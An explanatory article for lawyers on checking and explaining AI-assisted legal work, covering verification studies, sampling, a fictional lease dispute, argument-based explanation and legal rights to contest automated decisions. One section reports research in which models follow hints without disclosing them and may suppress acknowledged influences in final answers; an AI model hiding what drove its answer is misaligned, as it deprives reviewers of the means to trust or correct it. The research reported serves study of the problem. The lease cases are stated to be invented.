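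*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique of Yuvaraj on the Canadian legal website Slaw, argues that AI creates no new duty because lawyers already verify work by juniors and experts. It adds that many litigators cite cases they haven't read even without AI, that general chatbots are the wrong tool for legal research, and that humans make mistakes too. It also faults Yuvaraj for relying on dated studies of hallucination and for offering no practitioner studies or measurements of working time.

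The objection about existing duties is important because a lawyer who researches by hand also has to read the cases, so AI adds work only when the checking goes beyond that reading. The objection about human error is also fair because the Los Angeles court missed serious defects. In a wider audit of 188 of the court's default judgments, Worledge and colleagues found that it should have reduced the amount in 10% of them.

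A practitioner replied in the comments that looking for a nonexistent case can take a long time, and that textbooks and citators don't create this problem. That seems exaggerated, since a lawyer with a good database can usually check whether a case exists in minutes. The commenter makes a better point about omissions, which are hard to find even with a specialised tool. The critique doesn't address omissions or give measured times of its own.

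### Time savings after review

Some trials include at least part of the checking. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students with AI were 50–130% more productive on five of six tasks. Productivity combines the quality of the work with the time it took, so these figures don't show how much time the students saved. They also reflect only the checking the students chose to do, which may be less than a court filing needs.

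The Los Angeles trial gives the clearest evidence of when checking is worthwhile. Even with the time spent checking the AI's recommendations, students saved 30–34% of their time on the four requirements that involved searching many pages for particular facts. They saved 7% on proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt and 18% on the history of who owned it, but neither saving was statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. A firm can test whether a task qualifies by timing ten checks and ten answers produced from scratch.

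Other figures leave out much of the review. The law firm Ashurst found that AI saved 45% of the time needed for a first draft of a brief, or about 2.5 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says*. The firm compared the actual time with the lawyers' estimates of the time it would have taken without AI, and a first draft still needs a final check. *Parthenon Law* estimates that an AI agent takes roughly ten minutes to do work that takes a lawyer 12.6 hours, which makes it about 70 times faster. Neither time was measured, and the ten minutes don't include the lawyer's review.

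A co-author of *AI-Powered Lawyering* accepts part of Yuvaraj's argument. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, he writes that reviewing and correcting AI work has in many contexts been slower than producing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers, but he thinks the newer evidence favours AI. That evidence counts against the paradox as a general rule, but none of these trials required anyone to certify a brief to a court, the kind of work that most concerns Yuvaraj.

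### When a sample is enough

Checking a sample takes much less work than checking everything, and lawyers have long relied on it in technology-assisted review of large document sets. They measure the result by recall, the share of all relevant documents that the software found, and precision, the share of the documents it selected that are relevant.

Suppose the software selects 1,200 of 10,000 documents. Lawyers read all 1,200 and find that 900 are relevant, so the precision is 75%. They then read a random sample of 880 of the 8,800 documents the software excluded and find ten relevant ones. This suggests that the software missed about 100 relevant documents, so its recall is about 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true recall is probably between 83% and 94%.

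Williams explains that this works because the set of documents is fixed, lawyers can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. A party can meet its obligations without finding every relevant document. Courts have accepted the method for more than a decade.

In a brief with 30 citations, one invented case can lead to sanctions even if the other 29 are correct. A lawyer who checks ten of the 30 at random has a two-in-three chance of missing the invented one.

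Williams's conclusion that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents is right for a single brief, but checking a large batch of similar outputs is closer to document review. Suppose a tool summarises 2,000 leases that follow the same form. A lawyer can estimate the share of summaries with errors by comparing a random sample with the original leases. She can check for omissions too, because each lease contains everything its summary should cover. If she checks 60 and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, or 100 faulty summaries. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding which leases to read first, but not for telling a particular tenant when her lease ends.

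### Five tasks and how deeply to check them

How much checking is enough depends mainly on how much harm an error would do, who else might catch it, and whether anyone could still correct it. An advice letter to a client may need almost as much checking as a court filing, because the client will probably act on it and no opponent or judge will examine it first. The rules for court filings may also become more explicit. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

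The depths of checking below are judgments based on these considerations, since nobody has measured how much checking each task needs. A firm should check more after the model changes or when its reviewers miss too many of the errors planted to test them.

| Task | What a surviving error could do | Depth of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Internal summary of a document | Mislead a colleague, who can still open the original | Read the summary in full. Check every date, amount and name that someone will use. Compare a few random pages with the summary to look for omissions. |
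| Sorting thousands of documents by relevance | Leave out relevant documents or include irrelevant ones | Sample both the selected and the excluded documents. Estimate recall and precision, and repeat after changing the software's settings. |
| Internal research memo | Send the firm's work in the wrong direction | Open every authority that the conclusion depends on and check that it is still good law. Search afresh for contrary authority before anyone uses the memo to advise a client. |
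| Advice letter to a client | Cause the client to lose money or miss a deadline | Check every legal statement and fact, recalculate every deadline, and search afresh. A lawyer who knows the client's file approves the letter before it goes out. |
| Court filing | Lose the case, bring sanctions and waste the court's time | Apply all nine steps to the whole document, with no sampling of citations. A second person confirms that every authority exists and supports its claim. Repeat the check for anything that changes before filing. |

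## Explaining how a conclusion was reached

A lawyer who has checked an AI-assisted conclusion may still have to explain it to a client, a supervisor or a judge. That person may want to know which legal reasons support the conclusion, what the lawyer did to reach it, or how the model computed its output. Professional duties almost always require the lawyer to explain the legal reasons, sometimes the process, and rarely the computation.

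Suppose Pell Street Law represents a tenant whose lease ends on 31 December 2026. Clause 14 renews the lease for another year unless she gives written notice at least 60 days before it ends. Under the same clause, notice "shall be delivered by hand or registered mail". She emailed her notice on 12 October, and two days later the landlord replied, "Thanks, got it." In November he claims the lease will renew because she used email. The firm's research tool concludes that her notice was valid.

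### What a lawyer has to be able to explain

A tenant deciding whether to move out needs to know the legal reasons for an AI model's conclusion. A description of how the model chose each word would not help her. Under Rule 1.4 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer must explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions. A judge also needs the legal reasons, because a court can adopt an argument only if the law supports it.

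The process matters most when someone doubts the work. Rule 11 requires the signer to have made a reasonable inquiry, and judges who find invented citations usually order the lawyers to explain where the citations came from. Haddad should therefore be able to reconstruct what Lund, the paralegal, asked the tool, which sources she herself read, and what she changed.

The law treats human decision-makers in much the same way. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, point out that a person can explain a decision without tracing signals through neurons, and that explaining an AI decision likewise doesn't require tracing bits through a computer. They want an explanation to answer at least one of these questions:

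- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same?

Courts expect judges to give reasons for their decisions, not to describe what happened in their brains. Porębski writes in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary* that these reasons inform the parties and, more importantly, let a higher court assess the decision. In the United States, a judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness.

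### Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful

Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are not always faithful to how the model reached its answer, so a lawyer who offers them as the explanation may be wrong. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the question influences the answer through the written steps. If the model can instead go straight from question to answer, the steps may look plausible without having produced the answer.

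Researchers often test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that models followed cues such as an expert's suggested answer without mentioning them.

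In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested six types of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of candor. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports under 20% for what seems to be the same research, perhaps because it counts different cases.

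Barez, Wu and colleagues cite such evidence in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) to argue that written reasoning is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability, although it often improves a model's performance.

Later results vary much more. Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models mentioned between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced them, depending on the model. These rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

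Hints that appealed to the user's opinion are the most relevant to lawyers, because a lawyer's prompt often reveals which answer the client wants. The models mentioned only 53.9% of these hints. If Lund writes that the firm "needs to show" the notice was valid, that wording could influence the tool's conclusion without appearing in its reasoning.

A keyword search in the same study found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. The gap may instead arise because final answers are shorter and leave out most of the working. In either case, a lawyer who sees only the finished memo has less information about how the model reached its conclusion.

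Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful, because any short account of a complex calculation leaves things out. They repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed, meaning they were classed as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those explanations, such as replacing the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed another test.

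The researchers also generated many explanations for each question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model. But a one-in-eight chance of each explanation mentioning the hint would be enough to produce a figure of 88%, and a lawyer normally reads only one explanation. For hints hidden in the question's formatting or data, generating more explanations made little difference.

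The objection is fair about what "unfaithful" means, but it is less reassuring to a lawyer. An explanation that omits the decisive influence is a poor basis for trust, whether it is called unfaithful or incomplete.

Unfaithful reasoning may also be more common when the answer is wrong. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) analysed 1,303 pieces of reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Their counts imply that the reasoning was unfaithful for 45% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones.

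They also tested automatic ways to detect unfaithful reasoning. On wrong answers, none of the calculated measures did detectably better than chance. A language model instructed to judge the reasoning did better. Given one unfaithful and one faithful example, it would rate the unfaithful one as more suspicious about 83% of the time when the answers were right, but only 68% of the time when they were wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs the detector.

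*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers. However, it measured something different from Angdembay and colleagues, who used human labels. It calculated how far an answer depended on steps that should not have supported it. Answers that depended more on such steps tended to be more uncertain, but whether unfaithfulness is linked to errors remains unsettled.

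None of these experiments tested legal research memos, and most used small or older models, so their percentages don't apply to a product such as CoCounsel. But the experiments are enough to show that a lawyer shouldn't present a model's written reasoning as a record of how the model produced its answer. The lawyer can still use the reasoning to find points to check.

A lawyer can also test whether a tool's explanation is faithful. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes changing the factor a model called decisive and checking whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. Suppose the tool's memo gives the landlord's reply as the reason for concluding that the notice was valid. Haddad can remove the reply from the facts and ask again several times, since a model's answers vary. If the tool is still equally confident that the notice was valid, the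 reply was probably not decisive. Passing the test would support the explanation on that one point but would not show that the conclusion is legally correct.

### Why importance scores fit legal reasoning badly

Another family of explanations assigns a number to each input. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, estimate how much each feature of a case pushed a model's result up or down. Suppose a program predicts whether a court will uphold a notice, and gives the tenant's notice a high score. Its explanation might look like this:

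- the notice was in writing: +0.30
- the tenant gave 80 days' warning: +0.25
- the landlord replied: +0.15
- the tenant used email: −0.20

These numbers measure influence on a prediction, not legal relevance. The landlord's reply matters in law because it shows that he received the notice, and it matters only if courts accept actual receipt in place of the required delivery method. If clause 14 stated that notice by any other method had no effect, the reply might be legally irrelevant, even if most past tenants who got a reply had won. A negative score only reduces a total, so it doesn't capture how a legal exception can defeat a claim completely.

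Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that legal decisions need reasons that are contestable and defeasible, meaning they hold unless someone shows an exception. The landlord's lawyer can dispute a reading of clause 14 but cannot answer "+0.15". Porębski adds that methods such as SHAP and LIME usually give only partial information about a model and can be unstable.

Testing individual factors is more useful for detecting whether a decision depends on a factor that should not matter. In an example from Doshi-Velez and colleagues, an investigator changes only the applicant's race in a loan application and checks whether the decision changes. If it does, the investigator has evidence of discrimination without knowing how the system works internally. Deleting race from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination, because a system can infer race from other information.

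### Explaining a conclusion through arguments

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) compares several ways to explain legal AI. A system can cite a similar past case, but the reader has to infer the rule. It can state a rule, but this fails when no rule covers the facts or when two rules conflict and nothing establishes which one prevails. Prajescu and Confalonieri favour explanations made of arguments, because these show how someone could challenge the conclusion.

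The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts, which fit the tenant's case as follows:

| Part | The tenant's argument |
|---|---|
| Claim | The notice stopped the lease from renewing. |
| Premises (the facts) | She emailed it on 12 October, and the lease ends on 31 December. |
| Warrant (the supporting rule) | Written notice at least 60 days before the end stops renewal. |
| Backing (the source of the rule) | Clause 14 of the lease |
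| Qualifier (degree of confidence) | Probably |
| Rebuttal (a possible exception) | The clause also requires delivery by hand or registered mail. |

People often leave the warrant unstated. Writing it down lets a reviewer check whether clause 14 really contains that rule.

A second method, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, represents a dispute as a set of arguments and the attacks between them. The lease dispute has five arguments, and each one after A attacks the one before it:

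- **A.** The notice was valid because the tenant gave it in writing 80 days before the end.
- **B.** It was invalid because she used email, which clause 14 does not list.
- **C.** The delivery method does not matter if the landlord received the notice in time, as the state's highest court held in *Orrin v. Tallis*.
- **D.** *Orrin* does not apply because "shall" makes the listed methods the only valid ones, as an appeal court held in *Pask v. Wren Estates*.
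- **E.** *Pask* is different because the lease in that case also stated that no other form of notice would have any effect.

A program can work out which arguments survive. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. With all five arguments, it accepts E, rejects D, accepts C, rejects B and accepts A. The result changes each time a party adds an argument:

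| Arguments so far | Accepted | Did the notice stop renewal? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes |
| A, B | B | No |
| A, B, C | A, C | Yes |
| A, B, C, D | B, D | No |
| A, B, C, D, E | A, C, E | Yes |

Unlike a list of importance scores, this shows Haddad that the tenant's case depends on the difference between the two leases in argument E. If the landlord's lawyer finds a convincing answer to E, the tenant loses unless she has another argument.

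Some disputes have no clear winner under this method. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else affects them, the program leaves both undecided. Another of Dung's definitions, preferred semantics, produces alternative sets of arguments that can each defend themselves. In a traffic accident example, Prajescu and Confalonieri choose the larger set. Dung's definition does not compare sets by counting their arguments, and lawyers shouldn't either, because counting would let a party win by adding weak points.

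Other versions represent more of what courts do. One lets arguments support as well as attack each other. Another ranks the values that arguments promote, so that an attack fails if the attacking argument promotes a less important value than its target. If the state's highest court reconsidered *Orrin* and ranked certainty in contracts above fairness to tenants, argument B could survive the attack from C.

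But the program takes its arguments as given, so it would run the same calculation if *Orrin* were an invented case. Prajescu and Confalonieri suggest that argument-based explanations force an AI model to reason in a structured way, but this is true only if the system calculates its conclusion from the arguments. A language model that answers first and lists the arguments afterwards may have reached its answer in another way. The paper leaves tests in real courts to future work. For now, the method is better supported as a way for lawyers to lay out a justification than as a way to reveal how a language model decided.

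### Whether a checked justification is enough

Gultekin-Várkonyi advises lawyers to avoid generative tools altogether until someone completely solves hallucination and over-reliance, which the article considers impossible. Hallucinations bring nonexistent facts and authorities into the reasoning, so nobody can credibly justify a conclusion that depends on them. Over-reliance then keeps lawyers and judges from looking for these errors. Together, these effects can leave the legal guarantees of explanation and human oversight mostly formal. The article discusses better explanations as a remedy but still advises against the tools.

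In one of its examples, a Turkish enforcement office preferred ChatGPT's calculation of a rent to undisputed documents. The source is a LinkedIn post, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates the danger. An official who follows the chatbot against the documents cannot give the tenant or the landlord a legal reason for the decision.

The argument is convincing for unchecked output, but it doesn't show that a lawyer can't explain output they have checked. If Haddad removes an invented case and supports every remaining point with sources she has read, her explanation no longer depends on the hallucination. Human researchers also make mistakes, and firms still give them work. The case for avoiding the tools is stronger where people won't check the output, for example because they lack time. But the students in the Los Angeles default judgment trial caught more defects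 with an AI assistant than without one, which counts against a general ban, at least for narrow tasks.

Wehnert (2023), in *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes requiring AI output to be justifiable instead of explainable. For each claim a language model makes, a system would search trustworthy sources and show the user the evidence for and against it. The user would then decide whether to accept the claim. Wehnert acknowledges that errors in finding and classifying evidence would reach the user, and adds that a manual search can miss documents too. Showing contrary evidence is the most valuable part of the proposal, because a reviewer who sees only support for a claim has little reason to doubt it.

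People are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, so the law already relies on reasons that others can test instead of on access to a judge's mind. But a judge also takes responsibility for the decision, which a language model can't do, and the parties can usually appeal. The comparison with judges therefore supports relying on a lawyer's justification of an AI-assisted conclusion rather than on the model's own account.

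A justification has another weakness in close cases, where a good lawyer could argue respectably for either side. If Lund's prompt tilted the tool towards the tenant, Haddad might check every source and still defend a conclusion she would not have reached herself. She can reduce this risk by building the landlord's best case with equal care and then deciding which side's case is stronger.

No5, a barristers' chambers in England, argues on its website that a system's average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular answer is sound, and that lawyers can't defend an answer if they can't inspect the steps behind it. It says that adding agents, citations and checks to a workflow doesn't help if each stage relies on a hidden step in the one before. No5 says a solution exists but doesn't describe it.

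This objection seems to rest on a confusion between the model's steps and the lawyer's. In court, Haddad's colleague Brandt would have to defend the claim that *Orrin* applies to clause 14, not the calculations that led the tool to mention the case. Every step of the argument for that claim is on the page, where he, the judge and the landlord's lawyer can inspect it. The same is true when a junior colleague suggests a case after a sudden insight they can't explain.

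The objection is much stronger when the conclusion depends on something the lawyer hasn't reconstructed. The tool may have ranked thousands of decisions and shown Haddad eight, and reading those eight carefully won't justify the selection. Her own search for contrary authority replaces that hidden step with one she can describe. If an agent makes dozens of successive choices like this, she may have to redo so much of the work that the tool is no longer useful.

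Checking the written justification is also not enough when an AI system gives only a score. Suppose a judge sees an unexplained prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and then writes lawful reasons for detention. The reasons may be sound, but they don't show whether the score influenced the judge or whether something improper influenced the score. Porębski would rule out completely opaque systems whenever courts apply the law. In criminal cases, he would allow only models that people can interpret directly, since approximate explanations leave doubts that normally count in the accused's favour. Even a decision tree, which is a simple type of model, can fail this standard, since one with 10,000 branching points is practically unreadable.

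A justification is enough for a written legal argument if the lawyer has checked it independently by reading the sources, testing each inference and searching for contrary authority. For scores and discretionary decisions, people also need evidence of what influenced the result.

### A model explanation note

A full explanation takes time to write, so a firm has to decide which conclusions need one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that people usually expect an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one. A conclusion that a client will act on meets the first two conditions, and the known error rates of legal AI partly meet the third.

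The lawyer should write the note during the review, while the changes are still easy to remember. It belongs in the client's file, because it may contain confidential advice. The client can receive a shorter version with the conclusion, the reasoning and the remaining doubt. Haddad's note on the lease, whose facts and authorities are all invented, reads as follows:

| Heading | Haddad's note, 24 November 2026 |
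|---|---|
| Question | Did the tenant's email of 12 October stop her lease from renewing after 31 December? |
| Conclusion | Probably yes. |
| Sources read | The lease and both emails. *Orrin v. Tallis* and *Pask v. Wren Estates*, both in full from the court's own database. A citator search today found no later decision that overrules or limits either case. |
| Reasoning | Clause 14 requires written notice at least 60 days before the lease ends, and she gave 80. She used the wrong delivery method, but *Orrin* holds that this does not matter if the landlord received the notice in time. His reply of 14 October shows that he did. |
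| Contrary authority | *Pask* held that "shall" made the delivery methods in a lease exclusive. That lease also stated that no other form of notice would have any effect, and ours does not. |
| What the system did | Ortega approved this use on 23 November, because lease renewals are not on our list of permitted tasks. Lund asked the research tool about the notice and wrote that we "need to show" it was valid. The tool cited *Orrin* and one other case. I asked again without that phrase. The tool reached the same conclusion but added that "shall" might be a problem. The logs of both runs are in the file. I have not relied on the tool's account of its own reasoning. |
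| What the human changed | I removed the other case, which is real but concerns notice of rent increases. I deleted a statement that *Orrin* applies to every lease "whatever its wording". I added *Pask*, which I found in my own search, and changed "clearly valid" to "probably valid". |
| Remaining doubt | The state's highest court has not decided whether "shall" is enough to make a delivery method exclusive, and a judge could read *Pask* more broadly than I do. The landlord's reply shows that he received the email, not that he accepted it as proper notice. The last day for a new notice was 1 November, so the tenant cannot fix the problem by sending another. |

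## Contesting a conclusion from outside

When everyone inside a firm, agency or court has missed an error, only someone outside can still object. A challenger needs, in this order:

1. notice that AI contributed to the conclusion
2. the grounds of the conclusion
3. access to the material behind it, such as the sources or personal data
4. enough time, and a route such as a complaint or an appeal
5. a decision-maker who can change the result

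Suppose a legal aid office refuses to help a tenant because a tool scored her chance of winning at 34 out of 100. The refusal letter doesn't mention the score, so she appeals by sending more proof of her low income, which nobody had doubted. To contest the actual reason, she needs to learn about the score before the appeal deadline, and her appeal must go to a caseworker who is allowed to depart from it.

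Notice that AI was used matters most for scores and discretionary decisions, where people who don't know about the AI may use their only appeal to contest the wrong point. It matters less for a written legal argument, which an opponent can check regardless of who or what wrote it.

### A client who doubts the advice

A client has a strong claim to information but is often badly placed to use it. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, lawyers must disclose their use of generative AI if the client asks, and must disclose it without being asked if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. They don't have to disclose every use, so a client who doesn't ask may not find out.

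A short version of the lawyer's explanation note would give the client the grounds for the conclusion. The client can ask for the file to see the material behind those grounds. American states differ on whether the file includes a lawyer's internal notes, and prompts could be either included or excluded.

The client can ask the firm to reconsider or pay another lawyer for a second opinion, and either can still change what happens in the case. A complaint to a regulator or a negligence claim usually comes after the damage, and a negligence claim generally requires proof that the client would have done better with proper advice. If Pell Street had relied on the unchecked memo about the leak and lost, its client would have struggled to prove this because she had filed her original claim too late. She might have recovered only the cost of pursuing that claim.

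### People who have only the chatbot

People without a lawyer have to challenge the AI's advice themselves. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how they do this. It draws on 153 first-person accounts of using a language model on a real legal problem, written between January 2023 and January 2026 on three legal and three AI forums on Reddit. ChatGPT appeared in 90% of the accounts, and 77% involved drafting a document, such as a demand letter or a court filing.

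Only 17.3% of the posters reported checking the advice independently with another model, an authoritative source or a professional. This percentage seems to be based on the 156 posts the researchers had before removing duplicates, but the difference is trivial. Fifteen posters compared the answers of several models, which is a weaker check than opening the source. Another check, asking a Reddit community to assess the advice before acting on it, was reported by 30 posters (19.6%). Even if no poster did both kinds of checking, more than 60% reported neither. Some may have checked without mentioning it, so the share who acted on unchecked advice could be lower.

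Asking strangers has some value, but the most useful scrutiny came from the forums with the fewest comments per post. About 66% of comments in the legal forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in the AI forums. Posts in the legal forums averaged 2.5 comments, compared with 38.4 in the AI forums. An AI model classified the comments, and its labels agreed substantially with those of legal researchers on a sample.

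In some accounts, errors affected real legal matters. One user nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant because the model had invented a court's address. A landlord, however, waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the law. Owens and colleagues suggest that such letters can work because of their form and tone, even when their claims are unsound. The recipient of an AI-written letter therefore also has a reason to check it before giving in.

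Posters described a favourable outcome in 50% of the 18 accounts of disputes with a person who had no lawyer, but in only 26% of the 31 accounts of disputes with a person who had one. Both groups are small, and the outcomes are self-reported. The difference is consistent with lawyers contesting weak claims more effectively, but people may also hire lawyers for harder disputes.

### An opposing party

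An opponent in a lawsuit usually has most of what it needs to challenge a conclusion. The other side's brief states its grounds and cites public sources, the court's timetable allows a reply, and a judge decides. An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first serve the motion on the other side and give that side 21 days to withdraw or correct the document, but can tell the court without waiting that a cited case is invented.

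AI output is harder to contest when the other side offers it as evidence. Suppose the landlord submits an AI tool's estimate that the leak destroyed belongings worth only $900, and calls no expert to explain it. The tenant's lawyer cannot cross-examine the software.

Proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence would address this gap. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert, and the same evidence from a witness would have to meet the standard for expert testimony. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met that standard. The landlord would have to show that the estimate rested on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the tool had applied those methods reliably to this case. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

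A committee of the federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and accepted comments until 16 February 2026. Even if it is approved at every remaining stage of federal rulemaking, it could not take effect before 1 December 2027. In the meantime, an opponent can rely on existing rules, including one that requires a party to authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process produces accurate results. Rule 707 also would not apply to AI-written legal arguments, because a brief is not evidence.

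### Who can obtain prompts and logs

American courts have mostly refused to let opponents see a party's prompts and logs. They rely on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation.

| Case | Who wrote the prompts | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (federal court, California, 2024) | Lawyers | Yes |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* (federal court, California, 2025) | Lawyers | Yes, including the outputs |
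| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (federal court, Michigan, February 2026) | A party without a lawyer | Yes |
| *United States v. Heppner* (federal court, New York, February 2026) | A criminal defendant | No |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy* (Texas Business Court, June 2026) | A party | Yes |
| *Assini v. Hayward* (state court, New York, June 2026) | A party without a lawyer | Yes, conditionally |

Lawyers' prompts have the strongest protection. In *Tremblay*, the court held that they contain the lawyers' mental impressions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026). For prompts that parties write themselves, Arnold & Porter says the result depends heavily on the facts.

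*Warner* and *Heppner* show why. In *Warner*, the defendants wanted to know how a woman representing herself had used AI in the case. She could claim work-product protection because, as Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* explains, the doctrine covers material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. The judge also found that she had not given up the protection by using ChatGPT and, according to Dechert, considered the request disproportionate to the needs of the case.

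Heppner, who was facing fraud charges, had lawyers but used a public AI platform to create 31 documents about his case. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither lawyer-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them. The platform was not a lawyer, its terms gave Heppner little reason to expect confidentiality, and his lawyers had not asked him to do the work. A client who wants to test a lawyer's advice with a public chatbot should therefore ask the lawyer first, because the other side could obtain the conversation.

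In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), the plaintiffs subpoenaed an AI provider for everything that a defendant without a lawyer had used to draft his court papers, including prompts, uploads and outputs. Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena because, according to National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026), AI-assisted drafting can qualify as protected preparation for litigation. Williams describes the protection as conditional, since New York's rules still allow an opponent to obtain such material by showing that they have a substantial need for it and that getting an equivalent elsewhere would cause undue hardship.

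That test seems about right for legal arguments. An opponent who suspects that a case is invented can look it up without the prompts, and so has no substantial need for them. The need is greater when the AI helped produce facts. If a chatbot drafted a witness's signed statement, the prompts may be the only record of what the witness remembered and what the chatbot added.

### A person subject to an official decision

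Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people a right to contest some solely automated decisions. If an organisation makes such a decision on the basis of a contract or explicit consent, it must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their view, and a way to contest the decision. If it relies on a specific law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. This second legal basis matters most for public bodies, so a person challenging an official decision often has to look for the right in national law. After *SCHUFA*, a credit score can count as the decision, so the person may be able to contest it with the agency that calculated it.

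The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request under Article 22, which it can extend by two months in complex cases. But the GDPR doesn't specify how the human reviewer should reconsider the decision. A reviewer who only runs the same data through the same tool has not really reconsidered it.

The right is of little use to people who don't know why they lost. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused to explain the assessment fully, claiming the details were trade secrets.

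The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a formula or a list of every computational step is not enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be sufficient. It tied this right directly to Article 22(3), since people cannot effectively contest a decision they don't understand.

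The court required a case-by-case balance for trade secrets. An agency that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret.

If a similar explanation showed the tenant that a written lease would have raised her score from 34 to 46, she could send in her lease. But it might not reveal that the tool also marks down everyone from her postcode. Knowing what would change a result is more useful for correcting data than for exposing an unlawful rule, so she should ask which other factors lowered her score.

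Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including the courts' tools. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated. But it gives no right to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

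It is unclear when people can rely on Article 86. The EU has postponed the part of the Act that sets the duties for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is not in that part and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Read literally, the Act therefore already gives people the right. A deployer could reply that no system falls under Article 86 yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. From that date, deployers must also tell people when they use these high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about them, which would give people the notice they need to bring a challenge.

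### *Loomis* and the Houston teachers

American courts dealt with similar questions before generative AI and reached different results. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The company that made it treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate, that it reflected groups of offenders rather than him personally, and that it improperly considered his sex.

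The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and because the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court ruled that in future a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports must warn judges that the method is secret, that it relies on group data, and that its accuracy for minorities has been questioned.

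Checking the inputs would have let Loomis correct a wrong count of past arrests, but not challenge how much weight the tool gave to arrests. The warnings also went to the judge, who would have had to discount a score without being able to examine how the tool produced it.

Teachers in Houston had more success challenging their performance scores. Their school district rated them partly by a private company's calculations of how much they had improved their students' test results, and they could lose their jobs if they scored low. Neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but let them go to trial on the claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were wrong.

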